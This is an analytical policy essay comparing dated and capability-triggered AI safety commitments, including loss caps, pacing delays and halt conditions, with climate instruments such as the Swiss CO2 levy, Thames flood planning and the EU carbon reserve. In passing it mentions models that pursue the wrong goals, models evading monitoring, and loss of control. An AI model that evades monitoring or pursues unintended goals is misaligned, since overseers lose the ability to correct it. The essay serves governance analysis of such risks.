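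Kaplan also worries that if a cap kept companies from improving pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A cap that slowed progress but shifted it towards riskier methods might not improve safety.

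Larsen and colleagues also raise the problem of overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better ways to pretrain models while the cap stopped companies from using them. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, capability could jump as developers applied these methods all at once. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Emissions limits don't have this problem, since a manufacturer that burns less gas this year doesn't save up emissions to release when the rule ends. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

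Kaplan proposes tracking four measures instead of one: loss, the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the gap left by reinforcement learning. But it would also bring back the saturated tests and wide-ranging estimates that made Anthropic's AI research threshold so hard to apply, and loss is attractive largely because it avoids arguments over them.

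### Objections from both sides

Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, and the US government dismissed the idea as a hoax.

One argument against pacing is that slowing AI would also delay cures. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions in the September essay that doctors found a cure for the disease that killed Amodei's father only a few years after his death. If that forecast is right, some people will die in each month of delay whom AI could have helped save. Amodei accepts this because of the size of the risks, and hopes that progress will still seem fast. People who think the risks are small have no reason to accept the delay.

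Competition with China is the other main objection. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and two full 90-day waits could use up all of it if Chinese developers didn't slow down as well. Amodei proposes combining pacing with tighter controls on exports to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold back Chinese developers and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But under Amodei's proposal, the safety of a slowdown depends partly on export controls, which companies do not set.

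Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, the driver should stop, but Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. If AI needed six more generations to reach a decisive level of capability, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

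That is a fair criticism of the 14-day wait, which Amodei also describes as a small first step. It is less convincing against the whole package, because a 90-day wait required by law would add about a year and a half over six generations, and the proposed thresholds could stop a model altogether. Those stronger measures all need legislation or agreement between competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

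### How close do these come to a decarbonisation pathway?

None of these instruments yet sets a path over several years for a quantity of risk, as a decarbonisation pathway does for emissions.

Dated safeguard goals set deadlines without specifying how much risk must fall, like a schedule for replacing furnaces with no emissions figure. Anthropic could meet every goal on its list and still face more risk than before if the danger from its models grew faster than its safeguards improved. The list also covers a short period by climate standards. In October 2026, its latest target date was less than nine months away.

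A waiting period sets the length of a delay but not a final target. The closest climate equivalent would be a rule requiring a company to wait two weeks before opening each new factory, which would slow the growth of emissions but not stop it.

A limit on pretraining loss comes closest to an emissions limit, because developers can measure and control loss. They could set a dated pathway by agreeing on the lowest loss they would allow in 2027, 2028 and 2029. But loss doesn't accumulate as carbon dioxide does, and the danger at a given loss changes over time. If Ivanov's estimate held for the leading companies, capability would rise by about 21 points over three years under an unchanged limit, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's similar index. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to raise the minimum loss every year, forcing developers to pretrain worse models.

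## Which structure copes better with uncertain and abrupt risk?

AI developers adopted triggers partly because nobody knew when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Some now propose dates because their tests may detect those capabilities too late. The two choices address different kinds of uncertainty. People may not know when a danger will arrive, where its threshold lies, how bad crossing it would be, or whether anyone would notice. A rule that works well for one kind of uncertainty may work badly for another.

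### Four kinds of uncertainty

When it is uncertain when the danger will arrive, a trigger works better than a date. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and that if-then commitments settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that these commitments impose little burden until they are triggered. A dated goal can be set years too early, which wastes money, or years too late.

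The trigger loses this advantage if preparing takes longer than the warning allows. Preparation then has to begin before the warning, and setting a date is the obvious way to make sure it does. In practice, a risk is abrupt if it arrives before people can finish responding to the warning, so a danger with six months' warning is abrupt for a company that needs 18 months to prepare.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with uncertain timing differently, by concentrating on "anytime" safeguards, which developers can add to current models whenever they need them, and leaving aside research that might take many years. This is sensible if the danger comes soon, but if it comes later, a developer that prepared only this way may lack protections that take a long time to develop.

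Uncertainty about where the threshold lies is harder for a capability trigger to handle, because someone has to define the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two models from April 2026. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold for cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under that policy.

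A dated limit on a harmful quantity doesn't need an exact threshold, as the ice sheet example showed. AI has no agreed quantity to limit, but a dated safeguard goal has some of the same advantage, because the developer builds the protection without first deciding exactly which model would need it.

Uncertainty about how much harm crossing a capability threshold would cause matters more for deciding how much protection to put in place than for choosing between dates and triggers. It also strengthens the case for a halt condition. If the worst outcomes are irreversible, a few months without safeguards could do more harm than several years of delay, and a dated goal without a halt condition allows such a gap in safeguards.

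Dated commitments have the clearest advantage when people might not notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A capability-triggered commitment takes effect only once someone recognises that the model has met the condition, and developers have already had trouble interpreting their tests. If a company has promised working safeguards by year 3, it should have them in year 3 even if every test missed the danger.

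Climate policy mostly faces unknown thresholds and delayed evidence of crossing them. The emissions that create the danger are happening now, so governments don't need to predict when to start cutting them. AI developers face all four kinds of uncertainty at once.

### Dates, triggers and both: a worked example

A simple calculation shows how these uncertainties interact. All the numbers are invented.

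- A dangerous capability arrives at some time between year 1 and year 5, and every moment in that period is equally likely.
- The safeguards take 18 months to build.
- The developer gets a warning six months before the capability arrives.

Let T be the time of arrival, in years. People are exposed whenever the developer uses or sells the dangerous model without the safeguards.

With dates only, the developer starts work on the safeguards halfway through year 2, has them ready at year 3, and never halts. The capability has a 50% chance of arriving before year 3. If it does, people are exposed for zero to two years, or one year on average.

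*Average exposure = 0.5 × 1 year = 0.5 years*

Under **a trigger with a halt**, the developer starts work on the safeguards at the warning, at T − 0.5, and finishes 1.5 years later, at T + 1. It halts when the capability arrives, at T, and waits until the safeguards are ready. Nobody is exposed, but the halt always lasts a year.

With both a dated and a capability-triggered commitment, the developer starts work on safeguards at the warning or at the scheduled time, whichever comes first, and halts if the capability arrives before the safeguards. The safeguards are ready at year 3 or at T + 1, whichever is earlier.

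- If the capability arrives between years 1 and 2 (a 25% chance), the warning comes before the scheduled start and the halt lasts one year.
- If it arrives between years 2 and 3 (25%), work is already under way and the halt lasts half a year on average.
- If it arrives after year 3 (50%), the safeguards are waiting for it and there is no halt.

*Average halt = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375 years*

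Nobody is exposed here either. The average halt is less than half as long as with the trigger alone, because the developer has often done much of the work before the warning comes.

Now suppose that 20% of crossings go unnoticed for six months, with no earlier warning. The result for dates alone doesn't change, because the developer wasn't relying on the tests. With the trigger alone, people are exposed for six months in each missed case.

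*Average exposure with a trigger = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 years*

In those cases the developer also starts work late and has to halt for 18 months, so the average halt rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 years.

With both a fixed date and a capability trigger, the safeguards arrive by year 3 even if a crossing is missed, which shortens some of the exposure. A missed crossing before year 2.5 (a 37.5% chance) leaves people exposed for the full six months. One between years 2.5 and 3 (12.5%) leaves them exposed for three months on average, and one after year 3 does not expose them.

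*Average exposure with both = 0.2 × (0.375 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.25) ≈ 0.044 years*

The average halt is then about 0.356 years, slightly shorter than before only because for part of the time the developer does not know that it should halt.

All of this assumes that the developer stops when it promised to. If it doesn't, every month of halt becomes a month of exposure.

| Average years | Dates only | Trigger with halt | Both |
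|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, if the developer notices every crossing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, if the developer notices every crossing | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Exposure, if 20% go unnoticed for six months | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.044 |
| Halt, if 20% go unnoticed for six months | 0 | 1.1 | 0.356 |
| Exposure, if 20% go unnoticed and the developer ignores the halt | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Without the halt, the trigger goes from much safer than dates alone to much more dangerous, because the developer has promised to start work only when it is already too late to finish. With 20% of crossings unnoticed, the trigger beats dates alone only if developers honour the halt at least 64% of the time. The combination depends less on the halt, since even a developer that never halts exposes people for 0.4 years on average, slightly less than with dates alone.

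A more abrupt arrival also lengthens halts most under the trigger alone. If the developer notices every crossing but gets no advance warning, the trigger requires an 18-month halt every time. With both a date and a trigger, the average halt rises only from 4.5 to about 5.6 months.

But the dated part depends heavily on the date chosen. Under dates alone, average exposure would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 years if the developer aimed for year 2, but rise to 1.125 years if it aimed for year 4, which is worse than under a trigger whose warnings are prompt but whose halt is ignored. Whoever chooses the date therefore has to make the forecast that a trigger was meant to avoid.

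Whether a trigger alone is better than dates alone depends on how harmful exposure is compared with delay. With unnoticed crossings included, the trigger reduces exposure by 0.4 years but adds 1.1 years of halt. It is therefore better if a month of exposure does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a month of halt. Exposure to a catastrophic weapon would easily exceed that ratio, but exposure to a minor misuse might not.

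The example favours the dated approach in two ways. It assumes that the capability is certain to arrive, so the early work is never wasted. It also assumes that safeguards designed in advance are no worse than those designed after the developer has seen the dangerous model. In reality, the developer might spend 18 months building protection against the wrong attack.

### Will groups hold back from a threshold they cannot locate?

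Whether a developer honours a commitment to halt depends partly on what it expects its competitors to do. Each would like the others to be careful while it carries on. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate negotiations, using games in which people spend real money to avoid a shared loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that players cooperated about as well when they did not know how large the loss would be as when they knew it, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. Their second experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how precisely people have to know the threshold before they will cooperate.

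In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and contribute them to the group. The chips stood for cuts in emissions. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges before contributing.

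Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the threshold from that range after they had contributed.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups out of ten that were sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
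| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Self-interest could explain the collapse between the second and third rows, even though the range widened by only ten chips. Suppose a group is about to reach the top of its range and one player considers keeping back an expensive chip. That saves €1 and forgoes a €0.05 return, for a gain of €0.95, but it also makes the €15 loss more likely. If the range is ten chips wide, one missing chip adds a 10% chance of the loss, which costs €1.50 on average, so the player does better to contribute. If the range is 20 chips wide, it adds only 5%, or €0.75, so the player does better to keep the chip.

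*Widest range that supports cooperation = loss ÷ gain from keeping back one chip = 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips*

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each of the ten players would have gone home with €30 if they all gave everything, and €20 if they all gave only their cheap chips. They could see that cooperation was better for the group, but each did better by leaving the last few chips to someone else.

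Warnings could help by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie as the danger gets closer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell below the threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that had been given only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

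Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for those that never learned more than the original range. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 did not help, leaving the chance at 38%. A more precise warning that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61%. This increase was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each condition, but the more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game.

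Even with the precise warning, most groups contributed too little. They gave about $124 on average, when $132, or $22 per player, would have made them completely safe. Only two groups in ten reached that amount. A developer would make a similar mistake if it set its safety buffer around its central estimate of the threshold, since the real threshold could easily be lower.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

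The clearest lesson for AI from climate negotiations is that vague thresholds can damage cooperation even when everyone agrees that a catastrophe is possible. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes this finding as equally relevant to AI capability thresholds. METR, for example, estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but the range was wide enough for a competitor to hope that the danger was still some way off.

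But the exact widths from the laboratory don't transfer, because they depend on the stakes. If the loss in the 2014 game had been €150 instead of €15, then by the same formula cooperation would have been sustainable over a range of about 158 chips, wide enough to include the hardest version. A developer that expected to suffer greatly from an AI catastrophe might therefore be careful despite a lot of uncertainty. One that expected others to bear most of the loss would behave more like the students.

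The games also add up everyone's contributions, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. This describes emissions well but dangerous models poorly. If five developers protect their models against misuse and a sixth does not, an attacker can use the sixth developer's model. The other five can't compensate by adding more filters to their own products.

Developers or governments can also choose the threshold in an AI rule and make it precise, for example by limiting pretraining loss, whereas nobody can choose where an ice sheet's threshold lies. A precise number would make it easier to tell who had broken the agreement, but it would not deter anyone by itself because, unlike the players, a company that crosses it suffers no automatic loss. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need their own means of enforcement when fear of the threshold isn't enough, and cite the trade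 restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

### The best policy for an unknown threshold

Even a decision-maker with no rivals has to decide how close to go to an unseen threshold. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who sets a carbon tax while the climate might shift abruptly and irreversibly. The policymaker doesn't know where the threshold is, but learns about it in each period by watching how the climate responds.

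The possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax, by more as time went on, and lowered the best level of peak warming by up to 0.5 °C. The ice sheet example shows one reason precaution can become more valuable as warming continues. Suppose the world is at 1.5 °C and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between there and 2.5 °C. The next 0.1 °C then has a 10% chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 2 °C without crossing it, only half the range is left, so the next 0.1 °C has a 20% chance.

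In a later paper, *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) considered a policymaker who does not trust the probabilities either and dislikes that kind of uncertainty. In their simulations, this raised the optimal carbon tax further.

The reasoning applies to AI where developers move towards a threshold in small steps. If they don't know where the threshold is, they have reason to become more careful as they advance, and a run of safe models is not evidence that the next one will be safe. The reasoning applies less well where capability jumps, since a single new model might cover the whole remaining distance to the threshold. AI developers also have no counterpart to the carbon tax, which adjusts the danger smoothly.

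Learning is even harder if crossing a threshold has no immediate effect. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, criticise the many models in which a planner who sees no catastrophe can be certain that the threshold has not been crossed. They compare the real situation to skating on thin ice, which may crack some time before it breaks. In their model, the planner cannot see the crack. They call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past".

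The chance that a dangerous threshold has already been crossed falls as time passes without harm, unless people take new risks. Suppose q is the chance that a company's latest model crossed such a threshold, and s is the chance that a crossing would have stayed hidden until now.

*Chance of an undetected crossing = q × s ÷ (1 − q + q × s)*

As another invented example, let q, the chance of an undetected crossing, be 20%, and suppose that a real crossing has a 10% chance of coming to light each month. If nothing comes to light, the chance of an undetected crossing falls to about 19% after 14 days, 15% after 90 days and 12% after six months. A developer therefore learns little from the absence of accidents during a short pause between models, although the pause gives staff time to look for problems. If the company releases a new model every two months, each release adds uncertainty before the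 uncertainty about earlier models has gone.

Liski and Salanié find that a larger legacy does not always call for more caution. If holding back now would reduce the damage from a catastrophe already on its way, the planner should cut back sharply and relax later if nothing happens. If it would make little difference, the planner may do better to enjoy the benefits while they last. Similarly, a company that still controls a suspect AI model can reduce the harm by withdrawing it. Withdrawal achieves much less once the weights are public, so caution matters most before publication.

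That fatalistic reasoning can also be mistaken. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a series of decision-makers who ignore the evidence from past survival and overestimate the chance that they have already crossed the threshold, so they see too little point in holding back. An AI developer might similarly reason that its rivals' models have already created the danger. In the paper's model, lawmakers can't write a rule for every situation, but they can impose a temporary cap on activity at the start, which improves the outcome under broad conditions. If the decision-makers are too optimistic instead, a minimum level of activity can be better.

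The solution in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines features of dates and triggers. A regulator sets a cap for each period on how far a developer may scale up a technology, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Both scaling up and waiting produce information, but scaling up can't be undone and waiting delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm to others.

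They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the developer might learn. Roughly, the cap stops the developer from going faster, and if the developer chooses to go slower, it does so because of something it knows or fears, which does not leave society worse off. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway through. But the model has only one developer and a regulator who can fully enforce the cap, so it doesn't answer the objection that a foreign competitor would carry on.

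### What if nobody knows how long the safeguards will take?

The worked example fixed the lead time at 18 months, but nobody can give such a figure for unsolved safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that what a regulator can promise in that case depends on the kind of rule. A rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power makes the dates of development predictable but lets the danger vary. A ceiling on danger keeps the danger within a set limit but leaves the dates uncertain, because development takes however long the safety work requires.

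A regulator might want to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and also limit delay so that rivals don't catch up. Gan tests this combination in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. The cap is about 5% a month for three leading companies together, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

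Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet the ceiling. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months.

*Minimum time for safety research ≈ 5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months*

The company has 30 months in all, so the plan looks possible. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough. In that case, the company could not keep both promises under any rule, including one that combined dates and triggers.

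Gan also describes a policy that would work if research were at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year only on safety, then develops its models at the original pace. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company accepting that. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with seven and a half months of initial safety work would reduce the value of five years' services by 4.1%.

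These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and do not measure the real risk. Other forecasters put the danger much lower. A regulator who can't name a lowest plausible level of productivity could instead choose the fixed rule with the smallest worst-case regret, as in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Regret is how much worse a rule does than the best rule for the safety technology that turns out to exist.

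The best time for safety work depends on whether its lessons will last. If everything researchers learn from today's models also protects later ones, Gan finds that a 12-month pause should come at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of that knowledge becomes useless and stronger models make research three times as productive, the best pause begins after about nine months.

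Starting at once in that second case would leave a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 27%, so starting early adds fairly little risk. Waiting too long can be worse. In the version where knowledge lasts, a pause that begins after about month 17 of the 18 raises the risk, because the company spends the pause operating a model that is already dangerous, and little development remains to be made safer.

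## Where have dates and triggers already been combined?

Regulators outside AI have combined dates and triggers for years. Some of the clearest examples come from climate policy, which relies less on dates alone than corporate net-zero plans do. Switzerland, for example, set emissions targets for specific years and raised its carbon price when it missed them.

### Switzerland: missed targets raised the carbon price

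Since January 2008, Switzerland has charged a levy on the carbon dioxide from heating fuels such as oil and gas. In 2005, the government had proposed a single rate of 35 francs a tonne. According to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007), Parliament chose three conditional steps instead. The levy would start at 12 francs in 2008 if emissions in 2006 were less than 6% below their 1990 level. It would rise to 24 francs in 2009 and 36 francs in 2010 if emissions missed tighter targets for 2007 and 2008.

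*If emissions in year t are above target, the levy rises two years later: if E(t) > T(t), then P(t + 2) > P(t + 1).*

P is the levy per tonne. The rule has the if-then form of an AI commitment, but its condition is a missed point on a dated pathway. The government later added steps up to 120 francs, which are listed in droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012).

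| Year measured | Threshold, as a share of 1990 emissions, and the levy above it | Actual emissions | Levy two years later (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 94%: 12 francs | 95.4% | 12 |
| 2007 | 90%: 24 francs | Target met | 12 |
| 2008 | 86.5%: 36 francs | 88.8% | 36 |
| 2012 | 79%: 60 francs | About 82% | 60 |
| 2014 | 76%: 72 francs; 78%: 84 francs | 78.6% | 84 |
| 2016 | 73%: 96 francs; 76%: 120 francs | 75.2% | 96 |
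| 2020 | 67%: 120 francs | 69% | 120 |

Emissions missed the target in six of these seven years. The exception, 2007, is inferred from the size of a later increase in the levy. Swissinfo's *Authorities set higher taxes on home fuel oil* (2009) reports that the levy tripled in 2010, from 3 centimes per litre of heating oil to 9. The 24-franc step had therefore not taken effect, so emissions in 2007 must have met their target.

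Two of the later results were close to a threshold for the levy. Le News' *Big rises in Swiss carbon tax from 1 January 2016* (2015) reported a 21.4% fall in heating emissions since 1990. A 22% fall would have kept the levy at 72 francs instead of raising it to 84. Gerber's *Erreichung der Reduktionsziele des Kyoto-Protokolls II* reports a fall of 24.8% for 2016. If emissions had been one percentage point higher, the levy would have gone straight to 120 francs.

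With margins this narrow, the method of measurement matters. Federal officials estimate emissions from national energy statistics, multiplying the amount of each fuel by the carbon dioxide it releases per unit. They then correct for temperature and sunshine before comparing the result with the levy thresholds, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics* (2025). The correction can turn a rise into a fall. In 2013, a cold year, emissions rose by 5.4% before correction but fell by 1.7% after it, as The Local (2014) reported. That report implies the 2012 figure in the table, since it put corrected emissions in 2013 at 80.7% of their 1990 level.

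The rises were automatic only because the government had written fixed numbers into the ordinance. The underlying law, the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2011), let the government raise the levy to at most 120 francs after a missed target but did not oblige it to. A court challenge to the 2014 rise failed. According to the summary of the 2015 judgment in Omnilex (2017), a legal database, the court found that the government had the power to set the steps, that the rise was not improperly retroactive and that the statistics followed accepted principles.

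Economists estimated the levy's effect by modelling what emissions would have been without it. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Fact Sheet on the Impact Assessment and Evaluation of the CO2 Levy* (2018) reports savings of 4.1 to 8.6 million tonnes between 2005 and 2015. In 2015 alone, the levy cut the emissions it covered by an estimated 4.3% to 9.6%. The higher estimates include slower effects, such as people replacing oil heating, but also some savings that belong to other programmes. Excluding those savings reduces the 8.6 million tonnes to 6.9 million.

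Parliament's compromise gave voluntary measures a chance to work, but its low starting rate weakened the incentive to use less fuel in the meantime. At 12 francs a tonne, a household that burned 2,000 litres of heating oil a year paid about 60 francs, compared with about 600 at the final rate. The evaluation found that small companies with low energy use had little reason to respond at first, although some studied their energy use to prepare for later rises. The government's preferred flat rate would have been 35 francs from the start, whereas the conditional levy did not reach a similar level until 2010.

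The levy also depended on the country's total emissions, so a company could cut its own and still pay more. The business federation economiesuisse complained in *Bund erhöht CO2-Abgabe, obwohl die Wirtschaft ihre Aufgaben gemacht hat* (2015) that more than 3,000 companies had cut emissions by over 25% by 2012, beating their 20% target, and that the government was raising the levy anyway. Switzerland had partly addressed this problem by exempting companies with high emissions if they made a binding commitment to reduce them. Developers would have the same complaint about an AI rule that slowed all of them because one had missed a safeguard date.

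The Swiss CO2 levy stopped rising when it reached its maximum of 120 francs. In June 2021, voters rejected, by 51.6% to 48.4%, a law that would have raised the maximum to 210 francs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Swiss reject higher levy on CO2 emissions, key part of 2050 goal*. The levy rose to 120 francs the following January because emissions in 2020 had been 31% below their 1990 level instead of the required 33%, as Swissinfo (2021) reported. The law for 2025 to 2030 keeps the levy at 120 francs, and the government plans to rely on incentives and emissions trading after 2030, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss climate policy favours incentives over taxes from 2030*.

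Heating emissions have kept falling, and in 2025 they were 46% below their 1990 level. Officials attribute this to more efficient buildings and renewable heating, according to SRF's *CO₂-Emissionen aus Brenn- und Treibstoffen sind 2025 gesunken*. But Switzerland's total greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by only 27.3% by 2024, and the country has promised to halve them by 2030. In August 2026, the environment minister said budget restrictions would make that target difficult to meet, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland unlikely to meet emissions reduction target by 2030* (2026) reports. The levy will not rise automatically if Switzerland misses the target.

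### The Thames: allowing for the time it takes to build

The Swiss steps were scheduled by date, without allowing for the time people need to replace a boiler. London's flood planners base their method on that kind of delay.

The Thames Barrier is a movable structure about 500 metres across that protects London from storm tides. Engineers designed it to last until 2030 and to protect against a one-in-1,000-year flood, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. A major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024). To replace the barrier by 2030, planners would have had to start between 2000 and 2010, without knowing how far or how fast the sea would rise. The Thames Estuary 2100 project began in 2003 to deal with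 this problem.

The planners narrowed the choice to four pathways, which are sequences of actions for different amounts of sea level rise. All four begin with maintaining and improving the existing defences (Climate London, 2021). Planners can raise the defences as the water rises and choose between the more expensive options later.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how flood planners decide when to start work on a new defence. They choose an indicator to monitor, such as sea level, and the value at which the defence must be in place. They then forecast when the indicator will reach that value and subtract the time needed to prepare and build the defence.

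*Decision date = predicted date of reaching the threshold − lead time*

The forecast is uncertain, so the planners also work out an earlier decision date in case the sea level rises faster than forecast. At fixed reviews, they compare the forecast with observed sea levels.

Suppose, as an invented example, that London needs a new barrier before the sea rises another 40 cm, and that the barrier takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises by 0.5 cm a year, it reaches that threshold in year 80, so planners must decide by year 55. If it rises by 1 cm a year, it reaches the threshold in year 40, and they must decide by year 15. The faster rise halves the time until the threshold but cuts the time left to decide by nearly three quarters.

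The review dates matter too. If the planners meet every ten years, they have to decide in year 10, because the next meeting comes five years too late. The safety buffer in the AI example works the same way, with capability in place of sea level and model tests in place of reviews.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and co-authors generalised the method in 2013 as dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, planners identify the conditions under which it would stop being good enough, then estimate when those conditions would arrive in several possible futures. Only the date varies between scenarios, so a city can prepare a sequence of measures without first agreeing on a single climate forecast. The UK government's *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management* describes how such plans can prepare for 2 °C of warming while also allowing for 4 °C.

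The Thames plan had a ten-year review in 2021. According to the UK government's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the review found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades. It also found that most of the defences were still in good condition but were deteriorating faster because of climate change, and that planners needed to understand better how to manage the barrier and its closures. A trigger based on sea level alone could have missed the condition of the defences, but the fixed review gave people an occasion to look for problems that had no trigger.

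The plan's decision points show when people need to choose, but those people still have to agree, find the money and carry out the work. The UK government's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) acknowledges that no organisation is big enough to do this alone. The most expensive choices have not yet been made, so the plan has a much better record for monitoring and revising than for getting a new barrier built on time.

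The method suits sea-level rise because the sea rises little between reviews. If it could rise 40 cm from one review to the next, regular measurement would not give enough warning, however carefully planners allowed for the lead time.

### The EU carbon market: a trigger inside a falling cap

The EU's carbon market shows how a trigger can correct a dated pathway. Power plants, factories and other businesses need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU lowers the total supply, or cap, each year on a schedule set years in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, industry produced and emitted less, but the EU kept issuing allowances on schedule. A large surplus built up, and companies had little reason to cut emissions further.

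The Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, adjusts the supply of allowances without a new political decision each time. Linklaters' *EU ETS* explains that the reserve withdraws allowances when there is a surplus and releases them when they are too scarce. Once a year, the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation. If that number exceeds 833 million, the EU sells fewer allowances at auction over the following twelve months and puts the withheld allowances in the reserve. If it falls below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million.

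The size of the withdrawal depends on the surplus, as a notice by the European Commission (2026) sets out:

*Allowances withdrawn = the smaller of (24% × surplus) and (surplus − 833 million)*

| Surplus (million allowances) | 24% of the surplus | Surplus above 833 million | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 834 (invented) | 200.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,023.5 (end of 2025) | 245.6 | 190.5 | 190.5 |
| 1,148.0 (end of 2024) | 275.5 | 315.0 | 275.5 |

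The formula avoids a sudden jump at the threshold. If the reserve always took 24%, it would withdraw nothing at 833 million and about 200 million just above it. Companies would then have good reason to dispute tiny differences in the count. The gentler part of the formula applies when the surplus is below about 1,096 million, where the two amounts are equal. The surplus fell below that level at the end of 2025, and Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the reserve will take in 85 million fewer allowances than the year before.

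Withdrawing allowances affects the timing of emissions but doesn't by itself reduce the total that companies can eventually emit, because the reserve could release the allowances later. The EU has therefore also cancelled some of them, which tightens the overall limit. On 1 January 2025, about 270.5 million allowances in the reserve became invalid. They would have covered more than six times Switzerland's 2024 greenhouse gas emissions.

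In April 2026, the Commission proposed to end these cancellations so that it would have more allowances to release if prices rose sharply. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* describes pressure from politicians who wanted to weaken or suspend the market. In July, the Commission proposed further changes for after 2030. The reserve would absorb surplus allowances at a rate of 12% (European Commission, 2026). S&P Global reports that the cap would also fall more slowly, by 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, compared with 4.3% now.

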